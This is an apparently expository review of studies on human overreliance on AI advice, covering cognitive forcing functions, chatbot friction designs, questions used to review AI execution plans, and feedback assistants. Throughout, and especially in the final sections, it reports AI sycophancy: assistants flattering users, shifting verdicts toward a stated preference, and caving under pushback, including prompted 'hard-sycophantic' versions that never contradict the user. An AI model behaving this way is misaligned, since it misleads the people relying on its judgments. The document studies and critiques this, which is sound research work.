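The formula simplifies their account, and these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the person who wrote the business plan thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is wrong to say "it's ready." A proper check would take three hours, which the writer values at $40 each, and would catch an error half the time if there is one. Sending out a flawed plan would cost $1,000. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $100, which is less than the $120 it costs, so the writer sends the plan without checking it.

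| Change | Expected gain from checking | Further cost of checking | Does the author check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $120 | No |
| A mistake would cost $2,000 | $200 | $120 | Yes |
| The assistant sets out the forecast's assumptions, so a check takes one hour | $100 | $40 | Yes |
| The author must spend two hours on an assessment before seeing the verdict | $100 | $40 | Yes |

The last row describes a forcing function. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing makes relying on the AI take more effort. In the example, the author has already done two of the three hours and may as well finish. But the whole exercise has cost $120 for an expected gain of $100, so by the author's own estimate it wasn't worthwhile. It would be worthwhile if the author had underestimated the chance of error. At a true chance of 40%, checking would be worth $200. Flattery can lead people to underestimate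 that chance by making an assistant look more reliable than it is, and this may be the best argument for forcing people to think about evaluative requests.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Highlighting the path on the maze reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were laborious to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and worked less well. When the interface turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

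Overreliance also depended on the benefit of being correct. In a study with 114 people, it was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* similarly reports that paying for accuracy made participants seek and follow AI advice less often, and that their answers improved.

If this account is right, a designer can reduce overreliance by making the AI's answers easier to check, without making anyone wait. Partial explanations show some of the AI's solution and leave the rest for the user to work out. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. The cost-benefit account would predict this result when a complete solution is easy to verify, because a partial one gives people a reason to think but also more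 work.

An assistant's reasons for calling a plan "ready" are usually harder to verify than a line on a maze. They are more like the written directions, and fluent prose can persuade people who don't check it. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, cites research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. For the business plan, pointing to the spreadsheet row with the cancellation rate would probably help more than another paragraph of reasoning.

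### Whether interruption is all it takes

In a 2022 blog post, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described her disappointment with cognitive forcing. When studies found that people decided better after an interruption, she questioned whether that was really all they needed. If a pause fixes the problem, people can't have been deliberating before it, and we may learn more about inattention than about how to support a difficult decision. She thought the harder problems were those where people do deliberate, but from beliefs that lead them astray. For example, a founder who sincerely believes that customers never cancel could wait 30 seconds or 30 minutes and be just as sure of the forecast.

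Hullman also gave a counterargument to her own position, which is that asking people to stop and think may work better than most alternatives. She argued that it is more honest to credit the interruption than an elaborate explanation that happened to come with it. A commenter added that interruptions are harder than they sound, and recalled driving 45 minutes to work without paying attention to any of it.

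The best reply is probably Hullman's, in a follow-up comment. The effect of a plain interruption estimates how much attention alone can achieve, which makes it a baseline for anything more complicated. A company that claims its explanations improve people's judgment should show that they help more than a pause does. The meal experiment can't show whether they do, because all three forcing functions also came with the AI's explanation. People may have read the explanation more carefully, or just looked harder at the photo.

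In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest that experiments of this kind may themselves make people complacent, because they usually involve a long series of similar decisions. Someone who asks about one business plan might be more attentive from the start, and so gain less from an interruption.

### Judgments without a correct answer

Unlike the meal and maze tasks, many evaluative requests have no correct answer. People increasingly ask language models subjective personal questions, and *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that they underestimate how much they do this. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know how far their results apply to open-ended tasks or decisions without a correct answer.

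Part of the difficulty is defining a mistake. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice. That includes a scoring rule, which states how good or bad each outcome is. The best action is the one with the highest expected score:

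best action = the action *a* that maximises the sum, over possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × score for *a* if it happens)

In their example, booking a flight scores 0.5 if it is on time and −1 if it is delayed. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is delayed. With these scores, booking is better when the chance of delay is below about 36%. Someone who follows an AI's advice to book at a 30% risk of delay hasn't decided badly, even if the flight is delayed and the advice turns out wrong. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 gave participants enough information to support that conclusion.

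This criticism partly applies even to the meal experiment. Which ingredient has the most carbohydrates is a matter of fact, but the "correct" replacement was the one with the best harmonic mean of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. A participant could reasonably have weighed the two differently. Whether a business plan is "ready" is even vaguer until someone says how much worse it is to send it too early than too late.

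Some of the findings should also hold for open-ended judgments. People can skim a critique of an essay as easily as an explanation about carbohydrates, and extra effort is annoying whether or not there is a correct answer. Checks should also help with the factual parts of a judgment, such as whether the forecast allows for cancellations. It is less clear what a pause would do for someone judging whether the plan's opening is persuasive, because there may be no error to notice.

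Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested forcing functions on written work. With a language model's help, 34 people wrote answers to employees' questions based on a company document. The forcing functions required them to read the document first, highlight passages, or formulate an answer themselves. Overall quality rose, but the forcing functions did not significantly reduce the damage from the model's hallucinations. People often added the model's text to their own correct answers even when the two conflicted, which they could not have done in a multiple-choice task, where they must pick one answer.

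Sycophancy creates a problem that the meal experiment could not have revealed. Buçinca and colleagues expected that people who had already chosen an ingredient would be curious when the AI disagreed and would look at its reasons, but a sycophantic assistant seldom disagrees. The founder who commits to "it's ready" and then gets the same verdict from the AI has less reason to check than before, because the verdict looks like independent confirmation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a broader version of this criticism, comparing an AI that delays its recommendation to an opinionated adviser, Bluster, who merely pauses before speaking.

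The simulated AI also gave the same suggestion whatever the participant had chosen. A chatbot that asks for the user's answer first may treat that answer as part of the request, and the earlier framing experiments show that a stated view can shift the verdict toward it. An interface that makes people decide first should therefore withhold their decision from the model until the model has given its answer.

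## Six chatbots that slow down every exchange

In the decide-first experiments, the AI made one suggestion per question. A chatbot user can ask again, request a shorter answer or paste the reply into a document, so friction has to work across a series of exchanges. For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that each add a different kind of friction to every exchange. They had 24 people write one short text with each of the six, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI.

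### Three mechanisms, two designs for each

Chen and Gero first collected 73 friction designs from 24 recent papers on subjects such as social media, phone overuse and programming lessons. Most designs prompted the user to contribute something, restricted access to content, or changed what the system returned. Chen and Gero built two chatbots around each of these three mechanisms.

Think Multiplier and User Echo require the user to contribute. Think Multiplier rejects any prompt shorter than 20 words and limits its reply to about half the length of the prompt. User Echo accepts a prompt of any length, but the user must write a tentative answer before the model replies. The model then comments on that answer and adds further ideas.

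Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout restrict access to a reply that the model has already written. Hold Reveal blurs the text unless the user holds down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes both hands and makes copying impractical. Timer Lockout shows the reply for only 15 seconds each time the user moves a slider, and it disables copying.

Less is More and Elenchus change what the AI returns. Less is More gives one sentence per turn. Elenchus, named after Socrates' method of cross-examination, responds only with questions that challenge the user's premises. A founder who asked whether a business plan was ready might get "Have you considered how many customers will cancel?"

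### Slower than writing without AI

Each participant wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on topics that required no outside facts, such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. The order of the versions varied between participants. After each text, participants rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Later in the session, they did 50 arithmetic problems, meant to clear their short-term memory, then tried to reproduce what they had written.

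| Version | Workload, compared with the ordinary chatbot | Minutes per text | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall of own text (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | +3.44 | 4.5 | 4.71 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 3.2 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Think Multiplier | +5.73 | 6.6 | 3.92 | 0.61 |
| User Echo | +2.13 | 5.2–5.4 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| Hold Reveal | +4.55 | 5.2–5.4 | 3.00 | 0.61 |
| Timer Lockout | +5.65 | 5.2–5.4 | 3.21 | 0.67 |
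| Less is More | +4.56 | 5.2–5.4 | 3.38 | 0.59 |
| Elenchus | +5.59 | 6.1 | 4.25 | 0.78 |

(The time, ownership and recall figures come from adding the published differences to the ordinary chatbot's averages.)

All six friction designs took more time and work than the ordinary chatbot, and people felt more ownership of what they wrote. All but User Echo also improved recall by more than chance would explain. But every friction design took longer on average than writing without AI, by about 40 seconds for the fastest and two minutes for Think Multiplier. All but User Echo were also more work than writing alone. People felt more ownership of their text and remembered more of it when they wrote alone than when they used any of the chatbots.

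On these measures, people would have done better without a chatbot than with one that added friction. The comparison is a little unfair, because people could write about the topics from their own knowledge, and Chen and Gero didn't rate the quality of the texts. A founder assessing a revenue forecast may need information that the AI can provide. Still, a company that adds friction to keep people involved should compare the results with those from using no AI, as well as with those from its ordinary product.

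In a second memory test, people had to pick out one of their own sentences from four options, which included a paraphrase. With the ordinary chatbot, the published average works out to 15 correct answers from 24 people, compared with six expected from guessing. All 24 chose correctly with Less is More, and 23 did with Elenchus. No other friction design produced a significant improvement. Chen and Gero point out that these two chatbots most directly prevented people from adopting a finished paragraph. The result is roughly what one would expect, since people tend to remember what they produce better than what they only read.

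Writers seem to feel less ownership of their text even when the AI supplies very little at a time. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 people an editor that suggested at most one sentence, and only on request. Ownership was still 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale than when they wrote unaided, although the unaided task was an email and the assisted ones were a proposal and a cover letter. Similarly, Less is More raised ownership well above the ordinary chatbot's level but left it 1.33 points below writing alone.

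### How people adapted

Participants changed how they worked to suit each chatbot. With Less is More, they split the job into small requests. One participant asked for a thesis statement, then a first claim, an explanation of it, evidence and examples. Participants sent about six prompts per text on average, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot. With Hold Reveal, some asked the model to shorten its reply to a few sentences, so they had less to read while holding down four keys. With Timer Lockout, one participant gave up on the reply and wrote the text unaided.

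Others tried to make the chatbot work normally again. They had a strong reason to do so with Think Multiplier, which required a 100-word prompt for a 50-word reply, the minimum length of the assignment. One participant called this a bad trade. Another padded ordinary requests with long strings of repeated letters, and a third pasted the model's earlier replies into new prompts, which also allowed longer replies. Chen and Gero had anticipated padding and added a check for repetition, but it would be unlikely to reject the pasted text, which was fluent and varied.

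Think Multiplier builds on earlier attempts to make people write more. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), Joshi and Vogel had 31 people generate short stories from prompts with different minimum lengths. Their sense of ownership averaged 1.80 out of 7 for three-word prompts and 4.57 for prompts of at least 150 words, compared with 6.29 for stories they wrote themselves. In a second experiment, even longer prompts did not increase ownership further.

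In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), they then replaced the minimum with a physical task. To submit a prompt of fewer than 150 words, people had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The median prompt length rose from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. But in each case 16 of the 29 participants left their prompt at the same length after first trying to submit it, and most of these 16 had written fewer than 150 words, so they did the task instead of writing more.

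The people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) showed six designers AI ideas with every second word missing, ideas that appeared slowly, and ideas written as cryptic metaphors. Some designers used the delay to think of their own ideas first, but one who normally copied AI ideas word for word rejected all three versions as annoying. The link between needing friction and rejecting it is only a hypothesis, because the study was so small and everyone saw the versions in the same order, but it would explain why the intended users of an optional setting might not turn it on.

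### Effort on the task and effort on the interface

Chen and Gero conclude that the amount of added effort matters less than what people spend it on. People can spend it on the task, such as working out a position or putting an argument into words, or on satisfying the interface. One participant said that Timer Lockout kept them thinking about losing the information when they wanted to develop their ideas. Chen and Gero had already discarded several designs for this reason, including one that made the text shake and one that capitalized letters at random.

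The same design can make some people think more and others merely type more. One participant said Think Multiplier made them think and write more, so most of the points in the answer were their own. Another felt they were writing for the sake of writing, and the person who typed strings of letters wasn't thinking about the topic. A length rule can't distinguish between these people because it only counts words.

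When an interface adds effort to a request to judge a business plan, a simple test is whether that effort could reveal anything about the plan. A founder learns nothing about the plan by holding down four keys while reading "it's ready", but one who has to estimate the cancellation rate before reading the assistant's verdict might notice that the forecast leaves it out.

Chen and Gero's measures don't separate the two kinds of effort very well. Timer Lockout was among the most frustrating designs, yet only Elenchus had a larger effect on recall. Timer Lockout probably helped recall because people couldn't copy the reply and had to put the text together themselves. If so, a chatbot that only disabled copying might have worked as well with less annoyance, but the experiment didn't include one.

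Ownership is an even weaker guide, since people may feel more attached to something because it was hard to get. A company that tracked only ownership could think users were more involved when the interface was just more annoying. In Joshi and Vogel's slider experiment, median ownership rose from 28 to 48 out of 100. Longer prompts probably account for some of that, but across the experiment ownership was more closely related to mental demand (a correlation of 0.50) than to prompt length (0.28). One participant felt slightly more connected to the story because moving the slider had felt like work.

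Measuring what people can do afterwards is more informative. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven kinds of friction on 82 novice programmers, then refined two of them and tested those on 42 more. In the most successful design, the AI prompted learners to say what each step of a program should do before it revealed the code for that step. Learners' estimates of their own ability came closer to what they could do without AI, and their mental workload was no higher than when they simply received the code. So friction can improve people's judgment of their own ability, which is different from their judgment of the AI's answer.

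### Answering first or answering questions

User Echo and Elenchus come closest to a design for handling requests for a judgment. With User Echo, the founder would write an assessment of the plan before the assistant gave its own. With Elenchus, the founder would answer questions about the plan and never receive an assessment.

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, Elenchus raised ownership by 2.25 points and recall by 0.40, while User Echo raised them by 1.04 and 0.07. But Elenchus also raised workload more than twice as much as User Echo did, and frustration nearly three times as much. It especially irritated people who had already made up their minds. One participant knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, but the chatbot kept asking questions.

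User Echo probably did little for memory because people could give a position and then let the model write it up. One participant gave some thoughts on space exploration and then asked for a summary of 50 to 75 words. Still, in the interviews, User Echo was the friction design people named second most often as giving them the greatest sense of ownership, partly because they gave their idea first.

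That way of working can also make people forget where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, with or without a chatbot at each stage. A week later, the odds of correctly remembering an idea's source were 86% lower when the person had thought of it and AI had helped write the sentence than when the person had done both alone. A founder who worked this way might later be unsure whether an assumption in the forecast was their own or the assistant's.

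Answering first also takes time that people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), Zhi, Kumar and Lee gave 393 people conflicting documents and asked them to decide whether a town should accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better-reasoned essays than those who had it from the beginning. With only 10 minutes, those who had it from the beginning tended to do better. User Echo might therefore hinder a founder whose meeting starts in ten minutes, even if it suits one with a free afternoon.

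Questions have a similar drawback, and they can leave the finished work weaker than direct rewrites would. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduate students wrote mathematical problems and revised them with help from GPT-4o. Quality rose by 0.72 points on an eight-point scale when the model only asked questions, and by 1.95 points when it offered rewritten versions. Revision also took about half as long with the rewrites. The students could adopt the model's wording, so this doesn't show that they learned more from the rewrites, but someone who mainly wants a better plan quickly might reasonably choose them.

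None of this shows whether either design would help people judge a plan. Chen and Gero's participants asked for help with writing, and nobody checked whether they accepted bad arguments or rejected good ones. The experiment was also small, the texts were very short, and GPT-4o is several generations old. The most relevant evidence is an experiment by Danry and colleagues, cited in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026). People were better at spotting logically flawed statements when the AI gave feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw directly.

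How a chatbot chooses its questions also matters. Favero and colleagues built one for school essays that grades the parts of an argument as strong or weak, then asks about the weak parts without showing the grades. In a trial with 65 students, those who used it discussed ideas more than those with an ordinary chatbot, and about 40% of all the students improved their essay scores. The same procedure would work on a business plan only if the hidden assessment were sound. A model biased by "I think it's ready" might rate the forecast as strong and ask about something else.

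User Echo has the same weakness as any decide-first design that shows the model the user's answer. Elenchus at least gives the founder no verdict to overrely on. But if the founder had already allowed for cancellations and the plan was ready, Elenchus would keep asking questions and never tell them it was ready.

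## Asking questions between an AI's draft and its acceptance

Elenchus replaced the answer with questions, but an interface can also show the AI's finished draft and require the user to answer questions about it before accepting it. Ghosh, Sarkar, Lindley and Poelitz tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (January 2026). In their main experiment, 214 people reviewed documents written by GPT-4o, some with planted errors. The questions were cognitive forcing functions, like those of Buçinca and colleagues, but they came after people had read the AI's work.

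The questions were about the execution plan, a list of the steps the AI follows to produce the draft. Many AI agents now show users such a plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which evaluates this feature in Microsoft Excel, explains that a plan lets people catch wrong assumptions before the agent starts editing. Six steps are also quicker to check than a 500-word draft. But the AI also writes the plan, and people can rely on it too much. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), several software developers judged an agent's finished work by how good its plan looked.

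### Five documents, three of them flawed

| Document | Planted error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Library notice about three new services (a warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of a productivity app | A step that emphasises the positives |
| Persuasive essay on importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | No step for follow-up actions |
| Summary of new research on Anne Frank's death for museum executives | Needless steps on themes and on the diary's symbolism |

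Each error carried over into the draft. The app's users had complained about unreliable syncing, vanishing reminders and crashes, but the report described "a largely positive user experience" and reduced their complaints to "minor friction points". The researchers had told GPT-4o to include an error, but a sycophantic assistant might have written much the same for the product team.

For each document, participants went through the same sequence:

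1. They read the task and its source material, then clicked a button to see the AI's plan and draft.
2. They rated how well they understood the plan and, from 1 to 5, how close the plan and draft were to ready.
3. They answered the forcing questions. People in the comparison group just clicked "Proceed".
4. They rated readiness again.
5. They wrote feedback for the AI, or "No feedback" if they had none. Good feedback could earn a bonus.

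Participants then rated their workload. The researchers scored the written feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error or correctly found no problem. They also used it to measure overreliance on the flawed drafts and underreliance on the sound ones.

This scoring makes an open-ended judgment measurable, but it counts only the errors the researchers planted. The council summary, for example, also called the vote unanimous, which the transcript doesn't establish. Someone who noticed that but not the missing follow-up actions would apparently have scored zero.

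### What the questions ask

Ghosh and colleagues based their questions on two of the five critical thinking skills that the psychologist Diane Halpern described. The Assumptions questions target argument analysis, which means finding and judging the premises behind a conclusion. The WhatIf questions target hypothesis testing, which means considering alternatives and working out their consequences.

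With Assumptions, the user chose a step of the plan and selected the assumptions behind it from two options, or wrote their own. Users had to do this for at least one step, and on average they did it for several. For the flawed step in the app report, one option was "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important." The other was that a balanced view is more persuasive. The interface didn't mark answers right or wrong.

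With WhatIf, the user chose the most critical step in the plan and then answered "What happens if this step fails or changes?" Someone who chose the step that identifies frequently mentioned issues might reply that the report would miss the syncing problems. Another group answered the Assumptions questions and then the WhatIf questions.

The two sets target different skills and were also written differently. WhatIf used the same template for every document, while GPT-4o helped write the Assumptions options for each step, and some of these came close to revealing the error. In the council task, where the plan left out follow-up actions, anyone who opened the last step saw "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness" as one of the options.

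WhatIf may even have drawn attention away from the errors. A person looking for the most critical step will tend to pick a sensible one, so the needless steps in the Anne Frank plan were unlikely to be chosen. The missing step in the council plan wasn't on the list. A better result for Assumptions therefore doesn't show that argument analysis works better than hypothesis testing. Participants' accounts of how the questions had influenced their thinking don't support that explanation either. The Assumptions group most often showed signs of hypothesis testing, and the WhatIf group most often showed signs of argument analysis.

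### Better than WhatIf, but not clearly better than no questions

| Measure | How the groups compared | Statistically significant differences after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all documents | Assumptions highest, then both sets, no questions, WhatIf | Assumptions above WhatIf |
| Overreliance, flawed drafts | Assumptions lowest, WhatIf highest | Assumptions below WhatIf |
| Underreliance, sound drafts | Assumptions lowest, then both sets, WhatIf, no questions | No significant difference |
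| Changed readiness rating | Assumptions most often, then both sets, WhatIf, no questions | Assumptions above WhatIf and above no questions |
| Overall workload | Similar in all groups | No significant difference |
| Mental demand of the questions | Assumptions lowest | Assumptions below both sets |

(The correction allows for the number of comparisons, since testing many pairs makes it likelier that one will look significant by luck.)

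In the abstract, Ghosh and colleagues write that Assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". After correction, overreliance was not significantly lower with Assumptions than with no questions, although the abstract's wording suggests it was. The significant difference was between Assumptions and WhatIf, which had the highest overreliance of any group, so the gap could come partly from WhatIf making people's judgment worse.

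The gap was fairly large. If overall overreliance was between 30% and 70%, the published effect size (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1) implies a difference of roughly 17 to 19 percentage points. However, that effect size matches a test on 285 separate judgments, which came from only 95 people. Judgments by the same person tend to resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

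Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that allows for repeated judgments by the same person, but its results are confusing. It has this form:

log-odds of an accurate assessment = baseline + question group + personal traits + document + individual variation

In this analysis, accuracy is 33% with Assumptions, 42% with both sets, 52% with no questions and 58% with WhatIf. This is the reverse of the order in the raw data, yet the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. The most likely explanation is that the model predicts inaccurate assessments and the paper labels them as accurate. The results for the documents are also reversed, since people did worse on flawed drafts in the raw data but better in the model.

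If the labels are the wrong way round, accuracy was 67% with Assumptions and 48% with no questions, which would be good evidence that the questions help. If the labels are correct, Assumptions made people's assessments worse. The strength of the evidence is also unclear, because the paper gives two different probabilities, 0.2% and 33%, that chance alone would produce a difference this large between Assumptions and no questions.

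Dropouts may also have biased the results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started almost equal in size, but 60 people finished in the no-question group and only 45 in the Assumptions group. At least 14 people, nearly a quarter, must therefore have left the Assumptions group. If the least patient people left, those who remained would have been more careful reviewers on average, even if the questions had no effect.

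The changes in readiness ratings are weaker evidence than they look because the measure counts any change, including one from a correct rating to a wrong one. The advantage of Assumptions on this measure was also no longer significant once the analysis allowed for individual differences. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing evidence changed their ratings less often, perhaps because they had read more carefully the first time.

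The result for underreliance is more encouraging than in the meal experiment, where forcing people to think also made them reject more good advice. In this study, people who answered Assumptions questions rejected sound drafts least often, although the difference could be due to chance. Asking about a particular step may help people tell good work from bad, rather than only making them warier as a general obstacle does.

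The results also bear on Jessica Hullman's suspicion that cognitive forcing works only because it interrupts people. WhatIf interrupted people too, and it did no better than a "Proceed" button. The pause probably matters less than what the question leads people to look at, though the hints in the Assumptions options may account for some of the difference.

### What people found helpful

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that participants found WhatIf more helpful, even though Assumptions did more to reduce overreliance. The ratings only partly support this, because WhatIf scored higher than Assumptions for helpfulness in giving feedback, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants rated the two sets together highest, and significantly more helpful than either alone.

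The combination shows the gap between perceived and measured helpfulness most clearly. People liked it best, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance compared with any other group, and its questions were more demanding than the Assumptions questions alone. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a second set of questions may divide people's attention too much. A company that chose between these designs by asking users what helped would probably pick the combination, giving them extra work for no measured benefit.

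Buçinca and colleagues reported the opposite mismatch, in which users gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so user ratings seem a poor guide to whether friction works. Although people can tell whether a question made them think, they usually don't know which errors they missed.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people while they reviewed documents with Assumptions, with WhatIf and with no questions. Six liked Assumptions best, four liked WhatIf best and one preferred no questions. These preferences differed from the online ratings, perhaps because the interviewees could compare the designs, whereas each online participant saw only one. But the interviewees also reviewed the same two documents under each design, so they already knew the material by the second and third rounds.

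The interviews are more useful for showing how people check a draft. Five of the 12 participants began with the draft and paid less attention to the plan, and seven didn't look at the source material until the AI had produced its answer. The questions sent them back to the plan, and often to the source. Returning to the source may matter more, because a reader can't tell from a fluent report whether users hated the app's syncing. One participant skimmed the app report and didn't know where to start checking it until the Assumptions questions led them to a step where the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source.

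Some participants also thought the listed assumptions showed how the AI had reasoned. One said they "gave insight into how the AI thinks". But GPT-4o had written them in response to a separate prompt, which also asked for a distractor for each step. They are possible justifications for a step, not a record of why the model chose it. One option for the app report mentions a 300-word limit, though the task set no limit and the draft was 521 words long. Someone who mistakes a plausible justification for the model's actual reasoning may trust the draft too much.

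Displaying assumptions without asking about them may have a similar effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The tasks involved answering questions rather than reviewing documents, so the comparison is indirect, but the result suggests that a list people can skim is unlikely to provide the benefit of Assumptions.

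Interviewees disagreed about whether they would want such questions every day. Five would keep Assumptions, three would keep WhatIf, two would keep both, and two would rather have none. Those who disliked Assumptions mostly found it redundant when the AI's reasoning was already clear, and one called it "more annoying than helpful".

### A separate stage for evaluation

In an ordinary chat, drafting and evaluation tend to overlap. A founder who asks an assistant to write a revenue forecast may dislike the opening, ask for a change, and get a new version before checking the numbers. Ghosh and colleagues separated the two steps. Every participant saw the same prewritten draft, and their feedback didn't change it. Participants only had to judge the draft, and the AI couldn't respond to an objection by apologizing and rewriting.

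Holding the draft fixed also limits the experiment to measuring whether people get better at judging the AI's work. It can't show whether the AI's work or the finished document improves. For example, a founder might notice that the forecast ignores cancellations but then get a revision that handles them badly.

Participants who answered no forcing questions also went through an evaluation stage. They rated the draft twice and wrote feedback that could earn them a bonus, which is more checking than a normal chatbot requires. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding questions to an evaluation stage, but not the effect of the stage itself, which could be larger. Measuring that effect would require a group that could accept the draft immediately.

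The study also separated drafting from evaluation only for the human. GPT-4o wrote the drafts and helped write the Assumptions questions. Moving the evaluation to a new conversation or another model would be a different design. Using the same model for both matters less when researchers have planted the errors and know where they are. In a real product, a model that left cancellations out of a forecast could easily leave them out again when listing the forecast's assumptions.

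A real agent may also depart from its plan. Ghosh and colleagues ruled this out by making every draft match its plan. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* trusted that their agents had followed the plan. If the founder's assistant planned to "include customer cancellations" but left them out, questions about the plan would not reveal the omission.

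## An assistant that comments on a draft but does not write it

Ghosh and colleagues had people judge drafts that an AI had written. The roles can also be reversed, so that the person writes the draft and the AI may comment on it but not rewrite it. Such an assistant might tell a founder that the revenue forecast ignores cancellations, but the founder would have to correct the forecast alone. Naveed and Fain gave 198 people an assistant like this and varied how sycophantic it was. In a parallel experiment, 200 other people discussed policy questions with the same versions of the assistant.

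### Two emails and four versions of the assistant

In the writing study, each participant wrote two emails for tasks taken from practice material for TOEFL, an English test. In one, they told a shop that it had sent the wrong headphones, and in the other, they complained to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants typed a first draft on their own, with pasting disabled. They then asked the assistant for feedback in a panel beside the draft, revised, asked for feedback at least once more, and submitted a final version.

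The assistant ran on GPT-5.4-mini. It could point out problems, explain a rule of grammar, ask guiding questions and suggest a word or short phrase, but its system prompt barred it from rewriting the email or writing new paragraphs. These rules were the same for everyone. What differed was a further set of instructions:

- The objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, pointed out flawed reasoning unasked, held its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it, and skipped unnecessary praise.
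- The default version had no further instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic version affirmed the user first, raised concerns gently and treated pushback as a strong reason to move towards the user's view.
- The hard-sycophantic version never contradicted the user, even when it knew better.

The objective version also had instructions to stay respectful, so it wasn't a red-team mode that opposes whatever the user proposes.

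### What "I wrote" does to the feedback

Naveed and Fain also ran the four versions through published tests, including Sharma and colleagues' feedback test, which compares a model's comments on the same work with and without words such as "I wrote". GPT-4o judged which comment in each pair was more positive, once in each order, because a model may favour the comment that comes first.

| Version | User wrote the work | User didn't write it | User likes it | User dislikes it |
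|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 64.4% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 7.1% |
| Default | 79.5% | 45.6% | 94.7% | 2.2% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 81.1% | 39.1% | 91.6% | 0.8% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 80.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% | 1.1% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons, leaving out ties, in which the comment was more positive with the sentence than without it. If the sentence made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. The 79.5% figure means that when GPT-4o rated the two comments differently, it rated the comment on work the user claimed as more positive about four times as often as the comment on the same work unclaimed. For "I really like", the ratio was about 18 to 1. The 79.5% figure does not mean that four-fifths of the default version's feedback was too kind.

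The figures don't measure how much warmer the comments became or which comment in each pair was more accurate. Naveed and Fain also don't report how many pairs tied. If most did, the bias would appear in fewer conversations than the percentages suggest.

The objective instructions helped a good deal but left a bias of nearly 2 to 1 towards work that the user liked or had written. They did almost nothing to reduce the effect of dislike. When the request included "I really dislike", even the objective version was more negative in about 93% of the untied comparisons. This may be because its instructions mostly warn against praising and giving in, so a harsher comment seems to follow them. Leaving the preference out of the request, as the rewriting designs do, would address both the bias towards liked work and the bias against disliked work.

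Asking the model to flatter barely changed its feedback, because the default version was already so responsive to "I really like" that there was little room to go higher. The same instructions had a huge effect on facts. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the hard-sycophantic version ended with the right one only 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. How well an assistant stands up for facts is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a draft. (The fact test also rewards plain stubbornness, since the user in it was never the one who was right.)

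Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and others may behave differently. *Pander Score* (2026) measured how far 18 models shifted their stated belief in a claim to suit the user's stance. In conversation, the shift ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 points for GLM-5.2. Excessive praise also varies with the kind of work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found it in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral questions, but in only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry, where answers are right or wrong. GPT-5.4, the larger relative of GPT-5.4-mini, overpraised in 53.9% of its replies on moral questions. Most of this praise was for the user's answer, not the user's intelligence or effort, so users could mistake it for an assessment. A business plan involves both kinds of work, and one would expect more inflated praise for its vision than for its arithmetic.

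### More revision, but similar emails

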